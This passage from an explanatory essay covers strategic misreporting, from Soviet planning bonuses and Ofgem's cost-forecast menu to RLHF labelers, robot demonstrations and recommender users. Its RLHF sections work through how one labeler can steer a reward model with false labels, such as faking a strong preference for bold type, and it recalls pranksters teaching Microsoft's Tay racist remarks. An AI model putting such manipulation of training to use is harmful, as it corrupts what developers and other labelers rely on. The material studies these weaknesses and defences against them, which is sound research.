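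Other policies worked against the formula. Enterprises could have raised productivity by employing fewer people, but the authorities restricted layoffs and tightly controlled average wages. Enterprises were therefore reluctant to set themselves high productivity targets, and in 1973 planners made such targets compulsory. In 1979, a new resolution changed the basis of the bonus fund again.

In the late 1960s, Gosplan also began researching ways to judge from outside whether an enterprise's plan was demanding enough. Kushnirsky, whose institute did most of the work, saw this as an admission that incentives had failed to make enterprises set high targets themselves. The research continued throughout the 1970s, which suggests that planners still didn't trust the targets enterprises chose.

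Frequent reforms made it harder for managers to believe that any rule would last. Hewett (1984) describes new reforms every five or six years, a pattern the economist Gertrude Schroeder called a "treadmill of reforms". A manager who revealed his full capacity under one set of rules could expect planners to remember it under the next.

In practice, planners kept basing each year's targets on the previous year's results, a practice they called "planning from the achieved level". Linz explains in *Ratchet Effect* that managers responded by avoiding output much above the target and saving or unofficially trading the spare materials. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev's government lengthened the plan period to five years to weaken this incentive, but the ratchet effect persisted because bonuses still depended mainly on annual targets. In lecture slides on Soviet planning, Grigoriadis also blames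 the ratchet effect for the failure of "counterplanning", in which enterprises proposed higher targets than planners had asked for.

### A similar menu for British energy networks

Weitzman suggested that a version of the formula might help governments deal with public enterprises and contractors, which know their own costs better than the government does. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, later used a similar idea for the companies that run gas and electricity networks. These companies are monopolies, so Ofgem limits what they can charge, based on what it expects running the network to cost. A company that persuades Ofgem to expect high costs can charge more and keep part of the difference if it spends less.

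Ofgem's information quality incentive gave companies a menu. A company that forecast higher costs received a smaller fixed payment and kept a smaller share of any savings, but it also bore a smaller share of any overspending. The next table, from Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), shows a company's reward in millions of pounds when Ofgem estimates the company's costs at £100 million.

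| Actual spending | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |
| 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 |

In every row of Ofgem's menu, the company does best if its forecast matches what it spends. If it is unsure of its costs and doesn't mind risk, it should forecast its average expected spending, because once the forecast is made, each extra pound it spends costs it the same amount whether spending is above or below the forecast. The Soviet formula elicits a quantile instead, because a shortfall lowers the bonus at a higher rate than a surplus raises it.

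The reward for accuracy was small. A company that expected to spend £120 million but forecast £130 million lost only £0.13 million. In one of Ofgem's examples, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million received £12.1 million, when an accurate forecast would have earned it £12.4 million.

The table also assumes that the company cannot influence Ofgem's estimate. Suppose the exaggerated forecast of £130 million led Ofgem to raise its estimate from £100 million to £101 million. The company would then be about £0.35 million better off than if it had reported honestly. As with the Soviet tentative target, the scheme reliably rewards honesty only if the report does not affect the baseline.

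By 2018, Ofgem had found that companies had systematically forecast more than they now expected to spend, in some cases by more than 20%. It accepted that part of the gap might reflect real savings, but suspected that companies had exaggerated from the start. Its staff also thought the scheme was needlessly complicated. The official spending allowance gave the company's own forecast a quarter of the weight, which appeared to reward a high forecast, but other payments cancelled the effect. The staff showed that a simpler table could produce exactly the same rewards.

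Ofgem considered keeping the menu with stronger penalties. In the £105 million example, the inaccurate forecast would then have cost the company £2 million instead of £0.3 million. But a small difference between the company's forecast and Ofgem's could also have led to a severe penalty, even if Ofgem's was wrong.

Another option relied less on what companies said. Ofgem would let a company keep a larger share of its savings if Ofgem could estimate more of its costs independently, for example from past spending or other companies' costs. The company would keep 50% of any savings if Ofgem could independently estimate the costs of its whole plan, but 30% if Ofgem could do so for only £600 million of a £1,000 million plan.

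Ofgem dropped the information quality incentive from its next round of price controls. It introduced a Business Plan Incentive, which rewards companies for credible, efficient, high-quality plans, according to the consultancy Oxera (2025). Companies and the regulator still disagreed about costs. In 2020, according to Oxera's *RIIO-2 Draft Determinations*, Ofgem proposed to disallow about 20% of the spending that gas distribution companies had requested, although this included costs it planned to deal with separately once they became clearer.

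## When people who train an AI report strategically

Chatbot developers also collect reports from people and compute an outcome from them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a labeler reads a prompt and two outputs a model produced for it, then picks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The labelers' choices are the reports, and the finished chatbot's behaviour is the outcome.

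The developer fits the scores so that the gaps between them predict the labelers' choices. If r(y) is the score of output y, the usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a labeler prefers y to z as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

When two outputs have equal scores, the method predicts that labelers will split evenly between them. When the scores differ by 2, it predicts that labelers will choose the higher-scoring output 88% of the time. The method treats disagreement between labelers as noise around a shared opinion. When labelers want different things, fitting a single set of scores amounts to holding a vote.

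### A Borda count inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this vote is a Borda count. If comparisons are unlimited and each output can have any score, the fitted scores rank outputs by how often labelers prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank outputs in the same order as their average win rates. If labelers prefer an output more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, so the fit is best only when each output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, it then also means a higher actual win rate.

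Suppose the five voters from the earlier Borda example are labelers, and a, b and c are three outputs for the same prompt. Three labelers rank a over b over c, and two rank b over c over a. The table shows each output's average win rate when everyone is honest and when some of the labelers who rank a first pretend to prefer c to b.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 60% | 70% | 20% |
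| One labeler lies about b and c | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Two labelers lie about b and c | 60% | 50% | 40% |

With honest labels, the fitted scores are about 0.3 for *b*, 0 for *a* and −1.2 for *c*, although three of the five labelers prefer *a* to *b*. Two lies are enough to give *a* the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that labelers can have an incentive to misreport.

How much a lie changes the chatbot depends on how strongly the developer trains it towards high scores. Suppose the original model gives a and b equally often. With the honest scores, gentle training might make b 1.4 times as likely as a, while training ten times as strong would make it 21 times as likely. Under strong training, a labeler who can shift the scores slightly may therefore change the chatbot's behaviour a lot.

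Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of outputs. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win. Output a would then win with honest labels, and its supporters would have no reason to lie about b. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to Copeland's rule, so people must be able to gain by lying in some other cases.

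The result also depends on which outputs labelers compare. When everyone is honest, b always beats c, so adding five paraphrases of c would raise b's average win rate from 70% to 91%. Chatbots often produce many near-copies of the same answer. Whoever chooses the outputs can therefore influence the vote, just as whoever set the limits on the thermostat form could.

Pooling feedback can harm people even when everybody is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that asks users of its college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The majority gains slightly, while the students who need the money lose a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each output instead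 of a single score. This can show developers where labelers disagree, but labelers still have a reason to misreport.

### How much damage one labeler can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied labelers who care how the finished AI behaves. In their model, each of k labelers compares n pairs of outputs, and she cannot choose which pairs she gets. Every output has d measurable features, such as length or politeness, and a labeler's value for an output is a weighted sum of its features. An honest labeler chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with her true weights, while a strategic one chooses as if she had different weights. The developer wants the policy, meaning the AI's way of answering, that labelers value most on average.

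Suppose labeler 1 cares only about detail and labeler 2 only about warmth. Output *a* scores 0.5 on both, while output *b* scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, *a* wins with a total value of 1, against 0.75 for *b*. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, *a* appears to be worth nothing to her. Its total falls to 0.5, so *b* wins, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to do the best for the worst-off labeler.

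A lie can do much more harm if it concerns a feature that nobody cares about. In a numerical version of their example, four labelers care only about accuracy and a fifth cares only about British spelling, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bold type, but the fifth labeler falsely reports giving it a weight of 4.

| | Accuracy | British spelling | Bold type | True total value | Total after the lie |
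|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output a | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| Output b | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 40.0 |

The lie makes b win, so the fifth labeler gains 0.1 and the other four lose everything they had. She could not have made b win by exaggerating her interest in spelling, because a weight of 4 would have added only 0.4 to b's total. Lying about bold type works because b has a lot of it and no other labeler's choices count against it.

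She never states these weights, because the method infers them from her choices. To fake a strong preference for bold type, she has to choose the bolder output very consistently, even when the difference is small.

The example also works only if the method accepts a weight as large as the other four labelers' weights combined. If weights could not exceed 1, the lie would add only 10 to b's total, and a would still win easily. The result therefore shows what one labeler could do in the worst case, which may be far from typical.

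### What complete protection costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a fully strategyproof RLHF method can be very wasteful. Their proof turns any such method into a voting rule. To hold a vote among k people, we treat each option as an output with its own feature. Each voter becomes a labeler who values her favourite at 1, her second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. We then run the RLHF method and elect the output it chooses. If a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, she could also gain as a labeler by giving false labels, which the RLHF method rules out. The voting rule is therefore strategyproof too.

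By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the voting rule either has a dictator or can elect only two of the options. Suppose labeler 1 is the dictator, her favourite is everyone else's last choice, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method picks her favourite, which has a total value of about 1, even though her second choice has a total value of about k. If only two options can win and everyone agrees that two other options are the best, the method has to pick something worth almost nothing.

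Using chance does not help, because Gibbard's 1978 theorem shows that the only rules left are mixtures of these two kinds. In the hard cases, as in Dutta and colleagues' example, people have different favourites but the same second choice. That shared choice is worth about k, and any other option is worth at most about 1. But when there are enough options, every such mixture has at least one of these cases in which it rarely picks the shared choice.

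In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. With 100 labelers, that limit is 1%, and collecting more comparisons would not raise it.

### A median for each feature

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small remaining incentive to lie. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her own comparisons.
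2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that could plausibly have produced her choices.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Because each labeler has a range of plausible weights, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score every policy by its value under the least favourable of those medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The main assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature independently within fixed limits. If the features are brevity and thoroughness, the model must be able to reach the upper limit of both at once. The best policy then sets each feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if the median weight is negative. Labelers in effect vote yes or no on each feature, so a labeler who wants more warmth cannot gain by pretending to want less, and exaggerating how much she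 wants it changes nothing. If the features depend on each other, voting on them separately can go wrong, as it did with the fan and the window.

If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, a labeler could gain nothing by lying. With a limited number of comparisons, an estimate can have the wrong sign, so she may gain a little by exaggerating to make the sign clear. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from any lie is at most roughly proportional to √(d/n). Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler therefore halves the limit. The limit also depends on how well her comparisons cover everything the model might do, because a lie could push the model towards almost any behaviour.

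They also bound how far the result falls short of the best possible welfare. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the shortfall is at most

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term shrinks as more labelers take part, but the second grows. With ten times as many labelers, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The first term also relies on the median of the labelers' weights approaching their average as the group grows. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose 51% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 49% give it a weight of 3. The average is 0.96, so a welfare optimizer should raise the feature to its upper limit. But the median is −1, so the algorithm pushes the feature to its lower limit, however many labelers there are.

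### Voting on one choice at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how to combine the preferences people report, leaving aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy choices. They treat the finished model as making a long series of choices between two outputs and assume that a person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare from each choice. The developer can then hold a separate vote on each choice, counting only which output each person favours. This is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an output never makes the model less likely to give it.

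The developer can settle each vote by majority rule, or have the model give each output as often as people favour it. Under the second method, if 80 of 100 people favour the first output, the model gives it 80% of the time. On average, this has the same effect as picking one person at random for each choice and doing what she wants, so it is a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the effect on everyone's average welfare, or come as close to it as the developer likes, so the developer would not have to build 100 models and draw lots between them.

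Hylland's theorem ruled out every rule except random dictatorship, but it applies when people can value the options in any way. Wojtowicz and colleagues restrict the preferences people can have, so more rules are strategyproof in their setting.

Random dictatorship wastes welfare because it sometimes selects the output the minority prefers. If everyone in the group of 100 cares equally, majority rule always selects the first output, which pleases 80 people and displeases 20, a net gain of 60. Random dictatorship selects that output only 80% of the time, so its average net gain is 36, or 40% less.

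Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss using choices people made in four earlier studies. They compared random dictatorship with the highest total welfare any model could achieve. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a choice.

| What people chose between | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
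| Chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, but the food data came from only 19. The highest possible welfare is also a demanding standard, because a developer could reach it only if people reported honestly without any protection. The figures do not measure how much welfare would be lost if people lied to an unprotected method, so we cannot use them to judge whether the protection is worth the welfare it loses.

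In theory, the loss from random dictatorship can approach the whole gain. The worst cases occur when a few people care a great deal about something that most others mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in the four datasets. They also found that when people's choices were nearly free of noise, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the other methods they compared.

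Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF can itself work like a strategyproof vote on each choice if labelers always pick the output they prefer and the training comparisons resemble the choices that the finished model will face. This is compatible with the Borda result because the two results assume different uses of the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a model that gives the highest-scoring output, while Wojtowicz and colleagues consider one that gives each output with the probability that the scores predict. The ordinary Borda count, which people can manipulate, differs in the same way from the lottery based on Borda points, which they cannot. Because RLHF trains models towards high scores, the manipulable case is probably closer to practice.

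Even if the model follows the predicted probabilities, labelers whose honest choices vary can gain by lying. A labeler with a mild preference for one kind of output might pick it only 60% of the time if she answers honestly. The Bradley–Terry formula treats consistent choices as strong preferences, so she gains influence by picking it every time.

### Charging groups for their influence

A developer could also use payments. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model describing what it wants. The company maximizes the groups' total value, minus a penalty for changing the original model.

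Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating. Suppose two hospitals of equal size share a model that, before training, gives two answers equally often. Hospital A values the answers at 0.6 and 0.4, and hospital B values them at 0.3 and 0.7. If both report honestly and the penalty for changing the model is light, the trained model gives the second answer 88% of the time. If A instead reports 1 and 0, the model gives the first answer more than 99% of the time. A's average value rises from 0.42 to 0.60, while B's falls from 0.65 to 0.30.

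Sun and colleagues prove that a group can gain by lying, whatever the other groups report, if it prefers some outputs to others and gives every output at least some value. It can do this by understating how much it values its least favourite output.

An extension of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments removes the incentive to misreport by charging each participant for the loss its report causes the others. In the example, hospital A would pay about 0.01 if it reported honestly and 0.40 if it reported 1 and 0. The increase is larger than the 0.18 it would gain by lying. The payments also make it safe for groups to report their sizes honestly.

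This suits a company whose customers already pay for training. It would be harder to use with ordinary labelers, who expect the developer to pay them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical and designed their median method to work without payments.

### Paying labelers to look carefully

Payments to labelers can address a different problem, which is that careful reading takes effort. The developer often has no correct answer to check a label against, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that can still reward honesty. Some pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. A simple version pays two labelers when they agree, but they could then earn the money by always choosing the first output without reading the outputs.

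Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model labelers who decide both how hard to work and whether to report what they find. They define three desirable properties for a payment scheme, including one meant to rule out equilibria among uninformed labelers. In the abstract, they propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three.

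### Who gives the feedback

The labelers in most of these models care how the finished AI behaves, but many real labelers have little reason to. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the 19 who answered a survey generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair.

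The InstructGPT researchers wrote the instructions for these contractors and tested applicants partly on how often they agreed with the researchers' judgments. Agreement below 75% counted against an applicant. OpenAI did not ask the contractors what they personally wanted from the model, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "we are aligning to our preferences". A contractor who wanted to keep the job therefore had a reason to guess what the researchers would say, which is roughly what the researchers wanted contractors to do.

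Such a labeler resembles Myerson's manager on a flat wage. Carelessness among contractors is probably a bigger risk than attempts to steer the model. Companies have selected labelers in different ways. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic chose people who wrote well and found an agreement rate of only 63%.

Ordinary users have more of a stake in how a chatbot behaves than contractors do, because they will go on using it. By January 2024, people in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback on its models. One user among millions has almost no influence, but an organized group might have some, especially on a topic that few others rate. Developers also have less control over users than over contractors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, tests and questions with known answers are not feasible for anonymous users.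 It proposes showing users outputs from two models, one known to be better, and judging each user's reliability from their choices. This should catch people who click at random, but someone who wanted to promote a political view could choose the better output on all other topics and still appear reliable.

There is little evidence that people do this. Kleine Buening and colleagues only raise the possibility that labelers misreport to reinforce narratives they favour. Sun and colleagues tested profitable lies on real language models and showed that lying can work, but not that customers lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points to a related case in content moderation, where users change their posts to get past a filter. But those users are responding to a system that judges them and are not trying to change its goals.

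There is better evidence that labels can be wrong for reasons other than strategic reporting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labelers often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. When they removed the most inconsistent labelers from their data, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions, so collecting more of them would not have cancelled the errors.

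Removing inconsistent labelers may reduce this kind of error, but it would do little to stop strategic labelers. A labeler exaggerates a preference by choosing more consistently than an honest person would, so she would pass the filter. Her labels would then count for more because the inconsistent labelers were gone.

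## Inferring preferences from behaviour instead of asking

An AI system might not need to ask people what they want if it can watch what they do. A thermostat could detect when each person puts on a jumper, and music services already record which songs their customers skip. Behaviour can be more trustworthy than words, because a person bears the consequences of what she does. But once she knows that a system is learning from her behaviour, she can misreport her preferences by acting differently.

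Fickinger and colleagues call this situation a multi-principal assistance game. One robot serves several people with different preferences, which it doesn't know at the start. In the version they analyse most closely, each person first carries out a task while the robot watches. The robot then uses inverse reinforcement learning to work out which goals would make those actions sensible, and tries to maximize the group's total welfare.

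Gibbard's theorem still applies when people give demonstrations, because his definition of a strategy covers any action that affects the outcome. Suppose a demonstration affects the person who gives it only through what the robot does. If each person always has a demonstration that is best for them whatever the others do, the learning method must be a mixture of rules, each of which either lets one person choose or limits the robot to two possible actions.

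### The best false demonstration

Many learning methods describe behaviour by its features, such as the time spent on each chore, and make the robot match the average across all demonstrations. Suppose two people share a robot that does an hour of housework a day. Person 1 demonstrates 60 minutes of cleaning. Person 2 wants 20 minutes of cleaning and 40 of gardening. If he demonstrates that honestly, the robot cleans for 40 minutes and gardens for 20.

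Person 2 can do better by using the calculation that led Carla to report 37 degrees. Doubling his ideal and subtracting what person 1 showed gives −20 minutes of cleaning and 80 of gardening. He can't clean for a negative amount of time, so he demonstrates the closest possible split, a full hour of gardening. The robot then spends 30 minutes on each task.

With N people, write φ* for the features person i wants the robot's behaviour to have and φ_j for the features of person j's demonstration. Person i's best false demonstration has features as close as possible to

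Nφ* − Σ_{j≠i} φ_j.

Fickinger and colleagues measure closeness by squared distance, which makes this a least-squares problem that a computer can solve quickly. They tested the method on a small grid where a simulated person shows the robot a route. In an earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues found that the same person did best by being honest with one partner and faking with another. Like Carla, he has to know or guess what the others will show.

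### When acting falsely is costly

Person 2 paid nothing for his false demonstration. If he had been doing his own housework, he would have lost the 20 minutes of cleaning he wanted. Fickinger and colleagues use this cost to escape Gibbard's theorem. In their model, each person maximizes

β × (value to her of what she does) + (value to her of what the robot then does).

The number β measures how much the direct consequences of the demonstration matter compared with those of the robot's later behaviour. Suppose each person makes a single choice, and values are whole numbers from 0 to M. A person who acts falsely loses at least one unit directly, which is weighted by β, and can gain at most M through the robot's later behaviour. If β is greater than M, no false demonstration can benefit her, however the robot uses it.

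Fickinger and colleagues state the same condition for longer tasks, with M as the highest value of a single step. But one faked step could change everything the robot does afterwards, so for longer tasks M would have to be the highest possible value of the robot's whole performance. If values need not be whole numbers, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap in value between a person's best action and her next best, because someone who is almost indifferent between the two loses almost nothing by faking.

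A smaller β still helps. Suppose three people choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Each person's values for the options add up to 1. A person can gain by lying only if one of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. She gains by lying if she values her second choice at more than 1/3, which is true of one third of all possible preferences.

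Suppose people vote by doing what they vote for, and what they do matters to them as much as the group's choice, so β is 1. Someone who votes for her second choice then also loses the difference between her values for her first and second choices. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, she would gain 0.07 from the group's choice by lying but lose 0.1 directly, so she stays honest. With values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, she would gain 0.12 and lose 0.05, so she still lies. The manipulable share falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

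For complete safety, the demonstrations have to matter much more than what the robot does later. In the grid test, the strategic person had a reason to be honest only when β exceeded 100. The earlier paper gets a similar effect by having people demonstrate many times before the robot acts once. Suppose a person values her favourite action at 0.5 and the next best at 0.4. With 50 demonstrations, being honest less than 90% of the time is worse for her than being completely honest. But if the robot then acted 1,000 times, the same reasoning would require 50,000 demonstrations. This approach would offer very little protection for a household robot that watched for a week and then worked for years.

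Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. That is plausible, but fear of embarrassment also discourages people from showing sincere preferences their colleagues might dislike.

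Honest behaviour also leaves out much of what a welfare optimizer needs to know. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each shows the robot only a favourite, so nobody demonstrates the middle option, although it has the highest total value. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people take turns to act through the robot, which won't carry out the same choice twice for the same person. Impatient people then choose honestly, from their most preferred option to their least. The robot gives more points to earlier choices. Half the time it picks the final action in a lottery weighted by those points, and otherwise it picks any action with equal probability. This limits the worst-case loss of welfare, but in the example the middle option still wins less than a third of the time.

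### How people behave when a system is learning from them

Theorists have since studied labelers and the users of recommender systems, which choose songs or videos for people based on their past behaviour. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 model by Haupt and colleagues in which users exaggerate how much their tastes differ from other people's, with particular effects on minorities.

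Cen and colleagues also tested whether people change their behaviour based on how they think a recommender works. They recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told one group that the system would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, while the second averaged 6.4.

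Two results suggest that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Those told about listening time rated about three fewer songs than people told nothing new, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. The researchers had also promised half of all participants personal recommendations at the end, and these people rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped three more within the first five seconds.

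The experiment had no independent measure of what people liked, so it can't show whether participants who rated more songs rated them falsely. The survey that followed is better evidence of misreporting. Nearly half the participants said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked so that the platform would not show them too many similar ones, and others said they used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

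Most of these users were trying to help a system serve them better and had no reason to take anything from other users. Some people do try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who promote content together and cites evidence from grassroots movements.

Other experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to 24 offers to split $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet later. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did, but treated fairer offers the same. Participants received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down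 $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

Across five experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported that people rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI. The second experiment found this even among people who would never meet the AI they were training. When people who had trained an AI played again, they kept rejecting more unfair offers, even though the researchers had told them that nobody would use their choices for training.

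It is less clear that these people were being strategic. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this by having people train an AI that would respond to proposals, in some cases including their own. Participants rejected low offers, although someone who wanted to earn as much as possible should have accepted them, both for the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers from her.

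Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found more sensitivity to self-interest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, they report that people who knew their choices would train an algorithm for a future generation became more generous only if the algorithm might also harm them. In a later experiment (2025), they varied how much each person's decisions mattered to the algorithm. People chose more selfishly when responsibility was spread among many, although their incentives had not changed. An optimizer that learned from a large population could therefore underestimate how much people care about each other, even if nobody tried to mislead it.

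### Measuring value in the brain

If people can control their behaviour, an optimizer might look for a signal they cannot control. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (2009), Krajbich and three colleagues at the California Institute of Technology used brain scans to deter people from lying about how much they valued a shared good. In each of 50 rounds, they assigned each of ten volunteers a low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10) value for the good. The volunteer reported a low or high value, and after the experiment a program guessed from the volunteer's brain activity whether the assigned value was low or high.

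The good cost $5 per group member, and the group got it only if the reported values exceeded the cost. Each member then paid a tax that depended on their report and the program's guess. The next table uses the tax formulas from Krajbich's doctoral thesis (2011). A negative tax is a payment to the member.

| True value and report | Tax if the guess is right | Tax if the guess is wrong | Average tax if 60% of guesses are right |
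|---|---|---|---|
| High, reports high | $1 | $16 | $7 |
| High, reports low | $30 | −$20 | $10 |
| Low, reports low | −$20 | $30 | $0 |
| Low, reports high | $16 | $1 | $10 |

The organizers then adjusted everyone's tax by the same amount so that the taxes exactly covered the cost. The scheme resembles the bets that Cremer and McLean designed for auctions, with the brain scan replacing the other bidder's report. Because a volunteer's scan does not depend on what the other volunteers say, honesty is best on average whatever the others report. A volunteer with a high value gains by being honest if the program guesses right more than about 55% of the time, and for a volunteer with a low value, half the time is enough.

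The researchers told the volunteers that the program had been right 60% of the time in an earlier test. Volunteers reported a low value honestly 96.5% of the time and a high value 99.5% of the time. The scheme achieved 93% of the greatest possible gain. Without brain scans, the best strategyproof scheme that balanced its budget and left nobody worse off would have achieved 23%.

These results depended on what the volunteers believed. They estimated that the program guessed right 64% of the time, but its actual rate was 56%, with a standard error of 4 points, which may be little better than chance. The researchers had also shown them calculations proving that honesty paid best, so the experiment did not test whether people would work this out for themselves. At 56% accuracy, honest volunteers could expect to lose money in some groups, because the guarantee against expected losses required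 about 60%.

The scheme also fails if people can control the signal. A high-value volunteer who could make her brain activity look like a low-value volunteer's would report a low value and receive $20. Krajbich and colleagues let volunteers try to control their brain activity. They point out that an honest person has a reason to help the program guess correctly, but someone who can fool it reliably would do better by lying.

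The value people place on real shared goods may be harder to measure than assigned amounts of money. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* (Khaw, Grab and colleagues, 2015) compared brain activity with the values people gave for environmental proposals in a survey, and found no correlation in the brain areas that usually track value. Those areas may not register such goods, or the survey answers may not have reflected what people would really pay. Either way, scanning those areas could not have checked the answers. This is a problem for an idea in Caltech's announcement of the 2009 study, where Antonio Rangel, a co-author, imagined scanning a random sample of people instead of holding a vote on a new highway.

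### Predicting answers from other data

Krajbich's thesis proves that any signal even slightly informative about people's values, whether or not it comes from the brain, can make honesty optimal if money can change hands and people don't mind risk. An AI model's prediction of what someone wants could therefore serve the same purpose as a brain scan.

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey and was right about 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. It predicted their choices in economic games less accurately.

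A 2025 study by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues was less encouraging. They built a model of each participant from extensive earlier survey answers and tested it on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between the model's answers and the person's averaged about 0.2. Predictions were better for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate, so an optimizer that relied on these predictions might serve those people best. Newer language models have surpassed the ones used in both studies, so more accurate predictions are probably possible now.

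Greater accuracy would not make the predictions safe from manipulation. Park's participants had no reason to mislead the interviewer. If the interview had determined their taxes, they could have lied, and the model would have learned to predict the answers of the person they were pretending to be. An optimizer could instead use messages or purchases from before people knew how it would use them, but this would gradually become less effective as people adapted their behaviour.

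### Changing what one wants

If an optimizer could read everyone's preferences perfectly, false reports would be impossible, but people could still change the preferences it reads. Some doctors apparently changed the facts in a similar way by giving heart patients balloon pumps to move them up the waiting list.

If someone could gain by pretending to have different preferences, she can get the same outcome by actually acquiring them, even when the optimizer reads minds. The theorems about lying therefore also apply to people who can choose their preferences, provided they judge the result by their original preferences.

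People may not go on judging the result by their original preferences. Carla got a room at 25 degrees, as she wanted, by claiming to want 37. If she had really come to want 37, the optimizer would still have chosen 25, but her discomfort would have been 144 instead of the 16 she felt when everyone was honest.

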